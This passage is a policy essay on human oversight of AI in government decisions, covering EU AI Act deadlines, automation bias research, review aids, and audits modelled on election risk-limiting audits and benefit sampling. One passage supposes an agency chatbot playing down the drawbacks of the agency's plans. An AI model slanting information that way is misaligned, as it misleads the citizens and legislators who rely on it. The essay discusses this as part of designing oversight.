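By this reasoning, the Polish job centres' scores might have counted as decisions, since clerks almost always followed them. But the SCHUFA case was about a score that one organisation supplied to another. A ministry that calculates its own scores could argue that its officials have all the information they need and make the decisions themselves.

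### What the AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act also covers systems that only advise. It applies its strictest rules to uses it classes as high-risk, including many in policing, migration and the courts. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them.

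Suppliers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to trust computers too much. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) treats this requirement as an attempt to de-bias human oversight by law. But an official who is aware of the bias may still have no time to open the file. Her employer decides how many cases she gets, and the supplier has no control over that.

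The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the employer to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. A stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, requires at least two qualified people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities, which are probably the public bodies most likely to use the technology.

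None of these oversight duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the Act. The main dates come from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
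|---|---|
| Bans on some uses of AI, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Human oversight of listed high-risk uses, including policing, migration and the courts | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

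The Act does not cover high-risk systems already on the market before these dates unless their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) gives the deadline as the end of 2030, but that seems to be the deadline for certain large EU databases. A police force that buys a system in November 2027 could therefore use it for nearly three years without the Act's oversight duties. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, told Soares that the delay encourages companies to sell their riskiest systems early.

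The Omnibus also weakened a duty already in force. Organisations used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that they now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

For now, Article 22 of the GDPR is the main EU rule on human involvement in automated decisions. The European Commission has also proposed changing the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in August that negotiations were still going on. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft from the member states dropped a proposal to weaken Article 22.

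The US states of Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are combining human review with inventories of AI systems and assessments of their effects, according to a policy brief cited in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026). Spatola welcomes this but fears that policymakers will "confuse human presence with human judgment". A 2020 Washington State law could allow that confusion, because it lets agencies use facial recognition for some high-impact decisions if these receive "meaningful human review" but leaves open what makes a review meaningful.

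### Green's case against relying on review

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policies on human oversight, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Those that called for "meaningful" oversight did not define it, but they suggested that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh other information.

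Green argues that people mostly cannot do what policies requiring human review ask of them. Many reviewers already have the power to disagree with an AI's advice, but they tend to reject good advice and accept bad advice. Getting them to weigh other information is also difficult, because automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check. When police in London tried live facial recognition, they judged its matches correct three times as often as they really were.

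Green also argues that ineffective review does harm by making a bad system easier to adopt. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular. There is no reason to show judges a score that must not change any sentence, and if the score may change sentences, the court's doubts about its accuracy remain.

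The reviewer may also take the blame for other people's choices. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the companies behind the system also blamed its users. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective did make a serious mistake, but whoever gave him such an unreliable tool made that mistake much more likely.

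Green wants agencies to show in writing, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the kind of human review they plan. The public would then have to approve the plan. He does not want to remove people from these decisions.

### What can be said for review

*Better together* says that human oversight, besides correcting errors, makes a person accountable and lets somebody respond to individual circumstances with empathy. Green's Detroit example shows how accountability can turn into scapegoating, but he answers the point about individual circumstances less well. A claimant who lost her payslips in a house fire needs an official who can accept some other proof. A study of how accurately officials predict fraud would not measure this benefit.

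Some officials correct algorithms' errors well. Green himself cites a 2020 evaluation in Allegheny County, which found that child welfare staff overrode many of the risk score's mistakes. A small minority of bail judges did better than the algorithm they were given. People can therefore review algorithms effectively under some conditions, and an agency needs to find out whether its own staff can.

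*AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, proposes making tests of human oversight compulsory. In the researchers' own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even after being told how the algorithm worked. The researchers still think oversight can succeed, so they want evidence for each use. Green's similar proposal requires that evidence before a system is adopted. This seems right for important decisions, since an agency that tests its reviewers first can still reject the system cheaply if they fail.

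### Professionals overseeing a biased AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large test of this kind, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 "applicants" in Italy and Germany added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of an investment's proceeds to return to a lender. Then 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done more sums or returned more money.

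The researchers divided the professionals into three groups:

- 460 chose without AI.
- 474 saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality.
- 477 saw grades from an AI that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The researchers warned the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed a grade for each characteristic, so participants could see that a woman lost marks for being a woman.

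A conference summary by Gaudeul and colleagues reports that participants followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases whether or not it was biased, only slightly more often than if they had tossed a coin. Even this weak influence changed whom they chose. Without AI, participants tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the biased AI they favoured men. The biased AI also led them to discriminate against Italians.

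Participants' own preferences influenced their decisions just as much with AI as without it. Human review therefore failed to remove the AI's bias, and the reviewers added their own. The reviewers knew each applicant's gender and nationality, which they were not supposed to use and which the fair AI did not have.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, even the biased one. Rejecting discriminatory advice could therefore cost a reviewer money, a conflict that a duty to oversee does not resolve. The 13 participants in follow-up interviews and workshops put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on how their decisions turned out.

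Adding up numbers for a few euros is very different from a real job, and no one in the experiment stood to lose a home or a career. Participants had only a short list of facts about each applicant and could not ask questions. The experiment is therefore a good test of reviewers who see little more than the AI saw, but a poor one of caseworkers who can phone the claimant. In EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre recommends monitoring the results of AI-assisted decisions and giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases.

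### Four aids to review

The grades on the screen were a simple form of explanation, the aid policymakers most often suggest. Green cites experiments in which explanations did not help people use predictions better and sometimes made them trust wrong predictions more. In one, this happened even though the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. In another, people who could see how a model worked were worse at detecting its errors.

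Explanations can help when checking them is easier than doing the task alone and people have a reason to check, according to a Stanford analysis that Spatola cites. A reference to a law in one of Nevada's drafts probably qualifies because a referee can look it up in a minute, but a paragraph on why a witness is unreliable does not, because the referee would have to go through the testimony to check it. Explanations that are this hard to check take time to read and may lead people to accept more of the AI's mistakes.

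*Deciding first* has better support. A referee might write down "allow" or "refuse" before opening the AI's draft. Green cites two experiments in which prompts of this kind improved the decisions people made with an algorithm. But the referee must read the file to reach her own view, which takes up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. She might also cling to a wrong first answer and reject a correct draft. The Anthropic experiment also showed that an AI can still influence people who already have a view.

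*Stated confidence* takes almost no time to read, but it is useful only if the AI reports lower confidence when it is wrong. Suppose an AI makes 10 errors in 200 recommendations and marks 40 recommendations as doubtful. If eight of the errors are among those 40, an official who concentrates on them can find most of the mistakes. If the AI's stated confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, only about two errors will be among the 40, and she will probably approve the other eight without checking them closely. An office should therefore check how often the AI is wrong when it reports high confidence.

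*Seeded errors* are wrong recommendations that a manager plants among the real ones. At four a day, an official would see 100 in 25 working days. If she caught 40, her true detection rate for errors like these would probably be between 30% and 50%. The manager would also need to count how many sound recommendations she rejected, because she could catch every error by rejecting everything. Seeding may keep officials alert, because they know there are errors to find. But it takes up some of their time, and the office must remove every planted error before it affects anyone.

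### Two minutes and six seconds

An official who receives 200 recommendations in a seven-hour day has 126 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. At 240 words a minute, she can read about 500 words, or roughly a page. In that time she can compare a claimant's stated income with one payslip, but if the AI has written a page of reasons, she has time only to read them. A referee in Nevada takes at least 10 minutes to review a draft, and at that rate 200 drafts would take nearly five seven-hour days.

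She could instead spend 10 minutes on each of 42 recommendations and not review the other 158. Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and she catches 15% of errors when she hurries but 80% when she has 10 minutes. Skimming all 200 would catch 1.5 errors a day on average, while reading 42 chosen at random would catch about 1.7. The careful readings would also give the office a much better idea of how often the AI is wrong. If she could use the AI's stated confidence to choose 42 cases that contained half the errors, she would catch four.

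However, 158 people would receive a decision that nobody had reviewed. Under Article 22, the government would normally need a law that allowed such decisions and gave those people the right to have a person step in. If the reviewer skims all 200 cases instead, the office can tell a court that an official decided every one. Guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, which Green quotes, treats a rubber-stamped decision as an automated one, but somebody has to discover the rubber-stamping first. An office may therefore find it legally safer to skim every case, even though careful review of some would catch slightly more errors.

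If the 158 decisions were openly automated, people would at least know that nobody had looked at their case, but that would not be enough to protect them either. Green notes that many will not know they can ask for a human review, or will not have the means to do so, and that they may be harmed before they get an answer.

### What a reviewer needs

An office has to work out how long a proper review takes before it decides how many cases to give each reviewer. If a benefits file takes 10 minutes to check, 200 recommendations a day need about five reviewers working seven hours each. The AI Act sets no minimum time per case, so an office could give all 200 to one well-trained reviewer with full authority, who would have 126 seconds for each.

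Reviewers also need *information* that does not come from the AI, so they need access to sources such as the original documents and a way to contact the person concerned. Without it, they can check whether a recommendation is consistent but not whether it is correct. A bank clerk who saw only a SCHUFA score could not have found a mistake in the records behind it.

Reviewers need *authority to refuse* their superiors as well as the software. DOGE overruled the humanities endowment's acting head when he objected to the cancellations, although the decision was legally his. A real power to refuse would have stopped the cancellations until someone with legal authority had answered his objections.

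Finally, refusing a recommendation must carry *no penalty*, such as the trouble Polish clerks feared. Extra work can also discourage refusals. Allegheny County, for example, has required staff to justify overrides in writing and get a supervisor's approval. This may prevent careless or prejudiced overrides, which the Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests are a real danger, but it also lets a tired official finish sooner by agreeing. An office could reduce that temptation by requiring the same written reasons and approval for a random sample of accepted recommendations.

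## Ways to keep the ability to check, refuse and decide without AI

Officials rarely have time to review every AI recommendation properly. But democracies already use scanners to count votes without reviewing all their work or trusting their software. Most American voters use paper ballots, which scanners count. Officials keep the ballots, so people can read a random sample by hand afterwards to check whether the count produced the right winner.

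### Counting votes without trusting the software

Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, call a voting system *software-independent* if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. The software may still make mistakes, but somebody must be able to find them without relying on it. A touch-screen machine that stores votes only in its own memory fails this test because its software produces the only record of each vote. The published version of the paper (Rivest, 2008) adds a stronger standard, under which officials must also be able to correct the result without holding the election again.

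A *risk-limiting audit* checks the announced winner against a sample of paper ballots. If that winner actually lost, an audit with a 5% risk limit has at most a 5% chance of confirming the result. If the sample does not provide enough evidence to confirm the winner, officials count every ballot by hand.

Suppose the scanners report that Candidate A beat Candidate B by 55% to 45%. *BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012) describes a method in which auditors draw ballots at random and keep a score that starts at 1. Each ballot for A multiplies the score by 1.1 (twice A's reported share), and each ballot for B multiplies it by 0.9 (twice B's). The auditors confirm the result when the score reaches 20. If the candidates had really tied, each ballot would leave the score unchanged on average, so it would have at most a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of ever reaching 20.

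If 600 ballots split 330 to 270, the score just passes 20. The formula in *RAIRE* (2019) gives an average of 608 ballots for this contest. *DiffSum* (2015) uses a shorter approximation, where *r* is the risk limit and *m* is the winner's margin:

ballots needed ≈ 2 × ln(1/*r*) ÷ *m*²

With *r* at 0.05 and *m* at 0.10, this comes to 599. Turnout appears in neither formula, so auditors need about 600 ballots whether 50,000 people voted or 5 million. A closer result requires more ballots, about 15,000 at 51% to 49%.

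These audits take little work and are already in use. In July 2026, three Republicans and three Democrats in Boulder County, Colorado, compared 289 of about 100,000 paper ballots with the scanners' records and found no discrepancies (Boulder County, *Official Results for 2026 Statewide Primary Election Posted following successful Risk-Limiting Audit*, 2026). After the November election, Pennsylvania officials rolled ten-sided dice on a livestream to choose which batches to count (Pennsylvania Department of State, *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election*, 2026). Because the choice was random, nobody tampering with the count could have known in advance which batches would be checked.

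Wyoming used a simpler check, a hand count of 5% of the ballots in certain races. Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026) reports costs of about $70 to $500 in the counties that gave figures. In Campbell County, all ten discrepancies the auditors found were the human counters' mistakes. The hand count is valuable because it does not depend on the machine, even if people are worse at counting.

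Being able to check a result does not guarantee that anyone will. Only 24% of US states reported requiring a risk-limiting audit of election results in 2024, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *Errata Note 2024 Policy Survey* (2026). VotingWorks (2023), a non-profit that makes voting technology, notes that Colorado took eight years to introduce its audits. A government that waits until it distrusts its AI before learning to check it may likewise need years to develop that ability.

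The comparison with AI is limited because a ballot has a right answer, though Rivest notes that no correct outcome exists until the voter has chosen. Some benefit decisions also have a right answer, since a payslip either shows earnings above the limit or does not. The credibility of a witness is less clear-cut, and no recount could show that one budget was correct and another wrong.

Many other kinds of decisions also need a record that the software did not create. If an appeals office keeps the recording of a hearing, another referee can decide the case again. If it keeps only an AI's summary, the new referee can check whether the ruling fits the summary but not whether the summary left out the claimant's best evidence.

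### Five measures and how far they have been tried

Democracies could apply the same approach to AI through five measures. Two are established practice in some form, but most of the versions for AI are still proposals.

| Measure | What governments have tried |
|---|---|
| People decide a random sample of cases again | US states have done this for unemployment benefits since 1988 |
| Staff regularly work without AI | Airlines train pilots this way, but the evidence for offices is indirect |
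| Contracts allow exit, and offices rehearse it | Governments have left suppliers, but rehearsals are a proposal |
| People get notice, reasons and an appeal | Appeals are well established, but explanations written by AI are much newer |
| Elected bodies make the value choices | A Polish court enforced this for one system, but fuller schemes are proposals |

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls current projects on AI and democracy "diverse, fragmented, and boutique".

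### Deciding a random sample again

Every week, US states draw random samples of the unemployment benefits they have paid and the claims they have refused, and independent investigators re-examine them. According to the Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, most states check at least 480 payments a year. Each also checks 150 refusals of each of three kinds: those based on past earnings, on how the person left their job, and on other conditions such as looking for work. The department says the investigators contact claimants and employers to verify the facts in the file and find missing ones.

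In 2020, between 10% and 18% of refusals of unemployment benefits nationally were wrong, depending on the kind of refusal, according to *Proposed Performance Standards for Equitable Access to Unemployment Insurance* (2023), by NELP, an advocacy group for workers. In New Mexico, 45% of refusals based on past earnings were wrong. The pandemic made 2020 an unusually hard year, but these figures still show that an office needs to know its own error rate before it can tell whether AI has raised or lowered it.

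The samples are small, so the estimates are rough. In a specimen report from the Department of Labor (2025), investigators completed checks on 128 of about 24,000 refusals and estimated that 11.55% of refusals were wrong, give or take six percentage points. A sample that size would be enough to detect a doubling or tripling of the error rate under a new AI system, but not a rise of two points. Halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many cases. As with ballots, the total number of decisions hardly affects how many need checking. An office that spent two hours on each of 500 cases would need 1,000 hours a year, or half a full-time job, whether it made 50,000 decisions or 5 million.

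A random sample can easily miss a rare fault. If an AI system wrongly refuses one person in 1,000, perhaps because it misreads an unusual kind of pension, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none of these errors. The office would need complaints and appeals to find such a fault.

Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose *prospective benchmarking*, in which an agency would set aside a random group of cases for people to decide without AI, then compare the results with the AI's. An official who has not seen the AI's answer cannot be swayed by it, which is an advantage over checking finished decisions. The Dane County bail trial used a similar design.

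The main objection is that when the official and the AI disagree, the official may be wrong, as in Campbell County. An office could have a third person settle each disagreement without knowing which answer came from the AI. That adds to the cost, but only for disputed cases.

Finding errors is also useful only if somebody corrects them. NELP's *Workers Denied* (2025) notes that the Department of Labor wants the samples to reveal system-wide problems so that states can prevent future errors. The department publishes each state's results, so legislators and reporters can press a state that does nothing. An AI system's error rate should be public for the same reason. Nevada already takes part in the national programme, but the samples cover payments and refusals, not the appeal rulings that its AI tool drafts. The state would need to sample those rulings too.

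### Keeping staff in practice

Setting aside some cases for people to decide without AI would also keep them in practice. Suppose an office has 40 referees and decides 10,000 appeals a year, and a ruling takes two hours by hand but half an hour with AI. Deciding 5% of appeals by hand would take an extra 750 hours a year, about 1% of the referees' working time.

Each referee would then decide about one appeal a month without AI, and nobody knows whether that is enough. The closest evidence comes from pilots. Their recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew by hand than their total experience was. An office could find out by randomly giving some referees one such case a month and others one a week, then testing everyone on the same old appeals after a year. New referees would need much more practice, perhaps writing every ruling themselves for the first year.

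Claimants may reasonably object to having their cases used for practice. If the AI is more accurate than the referee, people whose cases the office sets aside for her to decide alone will get worse decisions. The office can avoid most of this harm by having the referee write and save her ruling, then open the AI's draft and resolve any differences before sending anything out. This still gives her practice and lets the office compare her rulings fairly with the AI's, while the claimant benefits from both judgments.

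Practice without AI is also easy to cancel. A manager with a backlog will see 750 hours of work that AI could do faster, and the harm from cancelling the practice may not appear for years. The legislature could fund those hours separately, so that the manager gains nothing by cutting them.

### Contracts that allow exit

A public body can make it easier to leave a supplier by securing certain rights before it signs the contract. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* recommends rights to audit the system and access its data, and *portability*, the ability to move the work to another supplier. A benefits office, for example, would need to be able to take its case records, the instructions its staff wrote for the model and the logs of what the model did, all in a format another supplier could use.

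The office won't know whether such terms work until it tries to use them. Once a year, one team could spend a week using a rival's model while another works without AI. The office could also run a new model on the 500 cases that investigators had already decided again and compare its answers with theirs.

The Pentagon's difficulty in removing Claude is the best evidence for rehearsing the removal of an AI system. A rehearsal might have shown in advance how much of Maven's software Palantir would have to rebuild. But this is only one case, and it does not show how much time a rehearsal would have saved.

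Rehearsing work without AI need not reduce an office's output much. If a tenth of the staff worked at half speed for one week, the office would lose about 0.1% of its yearly output. Suppliers may charge much more than that output is worth for good exit terms, since they profit from customers who cannot leave.

Staff know that a rehearsal will end on Friday, so they can put off the hardest cases until the following week, which they could not do if the supplier went bankrupt. Switching suppliers does not help if every supplier's model makes the same mistake. Rivest raised a similar doubt about running voting systems from different companies side by side, since officials would still have to trust software. The team that works without AI is therefore a more important part of the rehearsal than the switch to another supplier. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests that the state may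 need to develop its own AI for core government functions, which would reduce its dependence on suppliers but not on AI.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

People can challenge an AI's mistake only if they know that a government office used AI and why the office refused their claim. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* gives the example of a disability claim. The claimant would get a letter explaining which jobs the agency thinks she can still do and what medical evidence she would need to win an appeal, instead of a standard letter that cites a regulation. A language model could write such a letter for each person at little cost.

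A letter explaining a refusal might not give the real reason. The paper recommends checking an AI's explanations against the evidence in the file and against how the system treats similar cases. Suppose a letter says the office refused a claim because the March payslip was missing. An official could add a March payslip to a copy of the file and run the copy through the AI. If the AI still refuses the claim, the letter was wrong or incomplete.

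Appeals could do more good with AI than they do now. Correcting one official who misunderstands a rule helps only the people she deals with, whereas correcting a shared AI system helps everyone whose case it handles. But this happens only if the office corrects the system as well as the decision that was appealed. People won many individual cases against Australia's Robodebt scheme without changing its method. A law could require any office that loses an appeal because of a fault in its system to find everyone else affected and reopen their cases.

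If a court found a fault in a shared AI system and cancelled every decision it had made, millions of people might wait months for new ones, including many whose original decisions were right. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests that courts could often leave the decisions in force while the agency fixes the fault, unless the system has been refusing people who qualify.

Better letters and easier appeals will probably bring more appeals, and offices will have to pay for them. More seriously, many people never appeal, so this measure cannot replace random samples. It also works badly when software chooses whom to investigate. Engstrom and Ho explain that in the United States, a company that a federal agency targets for enforcement usually cannot challenge that choice until the case is over. If the company wins, the court need not ask how the software chose it. If it loses, the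 court can treat a faulty choice as harmless because the company had broken the law anyway.

### Leaving value choices to elected bodies

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* sorts government decisions by how much AI should do. AI would do the most in high-volume decisions that apply fairly clear rules, such as benefit claims. When agencies set technical rules, such as limits on air pollution, AI could summarise the science and model the effects, but it cannot remove scientific uncertainty. When they choose between values, such as how much economic disruption to accept for lower emissions, AI should only set out the options and who would gain or lose. The paper warns of "values laundering", in which an agency hides a political choice behind a calculation that looks neutral.

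A system that makes routine decisions can still contain a political choice. For example, a fraud detector might stop suspicious benefit payments. On a strict setting, it catches 80 of every 100 frauds and wrongly stops 400 honest people's payments. On a lenient setting, it catches 60 frauds and wrongly stops 100. The strict setting wrongly stops payments to 15 more honest people for each extra fraud it catches. A legislature should decide whether that is acceptable, even though each decision to stop a payment looks like a simple application of the rules.

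To expose such choices, the paper proposes that agencies keep a *Model and System Dossier* for each system, recording its purpose, data and performance, whether officials overrule it, and how it has changed. Agencies would also have to explain how they chose between different kinds of error and give notice of any update that significantly changed the results. An update that raised benefit refusals from 20% to 26% might in effect change the law, and the agency might then have to follow the process for changing a rule.

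Under "deference to audit", courts would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had kept a proper dossier and independent auditors had confirmed that it met the required standards. Challengers could still win by identifying a specific flaw. The auditors would include a unit inside the agency, outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office (which audits the federal government for Congress), and a central office for the most important systems.

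Rivest's work on voting suggests a weakness in this plan. He advises, "Verify the election results, not the voting system", because complex software is too hard to prove correct. Much of the dossier describes the system rather than its decisions, so an agency could keep excellent records of an AI that makes bad decisions. Courts should therefore presume that the system is sound only if people have also re-decided a random sample of its cases. This would be a modest addition, since the plan already includes performance tests.

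According to the paper, the scheme is worth having only if the cost of auditing grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems. Otherwise, the dossier will just be more paperwork. Nobody has run the scheme long enough to know whether it meets this condition.

A more basic objection is that legislatures often avoid hard choices or cannot agree on them, so an agency has to decide. A second-best rule would make the agency publish its choice in plain terms, such as 15 honest people flagged for each extra fraud caught, and give the legislature a fixed period to change it. This would take some of the legislature's time, but much less than it would need to set every threshold itself.

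### Giving overseers their own AI

Legislators have small staffs, and the documents behind a single regulation can be very long. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes an AI that congressional staff could question about those documents. They might ask which assumptions a cost estimate depends on and how the estimate would change under different assumptions. A member of parliament could use a similar tool to see how the choice between two budgets depends on the poverty forecast.

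Citizens could use AI to understand a proposed rule and turn a complaint into an objection that the agency has to answer. The paper notes that an agency's chatbot might play down the drawbacks of the agency's plans, and that campaigners could flood the agency with comments from invented people. It suggests that Congress's research and audit offices could develop tools for legislators, so that Congress would not have to rely on the executive's AI. Opposition parties should have the same access as the governing party. Boulder County's audit board is a good model because each party has a reason to look for mistakes that the other would prefer to miss.

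If parliament can understand a ministry's AI system only by using an AI system of its own, it may have become dependent on AI as well. This concern is valid when parliament's system reports no problems, because parliament then has to trust it. The concern is much weaker when the system identifies a problem that people can check for themselves, such as the drafting mistake in Estonia's gambling tax.

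People still need to check a random sample of the decisions an AI has passed as sound, because otherwise they cannot estimate how many errors it missed. Suppose an auditor's AI examines 100,000 benefit decisions and flags 2,000. Staff look at all 2,000, and also at 500 chosen at random from the other 98,000. If they find no errors among the 500, they can be 95% confident that the AI missed no more than about 600.

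Georgia also combines machine and human checks. After the November 2026 election, the company Enhanced Voting checked images of the state's 4.2 million ballots and found discrepancies in 204, according to CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026). This check covered every ballot, but it relied on images made by machines. For the human check, the state requires risk-limiting audits, with a risk limit of 6% this year and 5% or less from 2028, according to Verified Voting's *Georgia Audit Laws*.

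### What restraint costs

Caution about AI can also hurt people. A claimant who waits four months for a careful human ruling may lose her home, and the ruling may still be wrong. Safeguards can pile up until government hardly works. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* cites the revision of a US standard for fine particles in the air. Changing that one number took three years, and officials had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page introduction.

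The five measures are worth adopting because they take up only a small share of the work. Suppose an office handles 10,000 cases a year, and officials get 13% wrong while AI gets 5% wrong. Banning the AI would mean 800 more wrong decisions a year. Setting aside 5% of cases for officials would mean 40 more, and probably fewer if they compared their rulings with the AI's before sending them out. The office would then learn if the AI's error rate had risen, and it would still employ people who could decide a case without it.

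A government can also relax some measures in an emergency. Benefit claims in Nevada rose tenfold in 2020. An office facing a surge like that could reasonably stop practising work without AI for a few months and assign all its staff to the backlog. It should still check a random sample of claims, because a new software mistake could affect ten times as many people.
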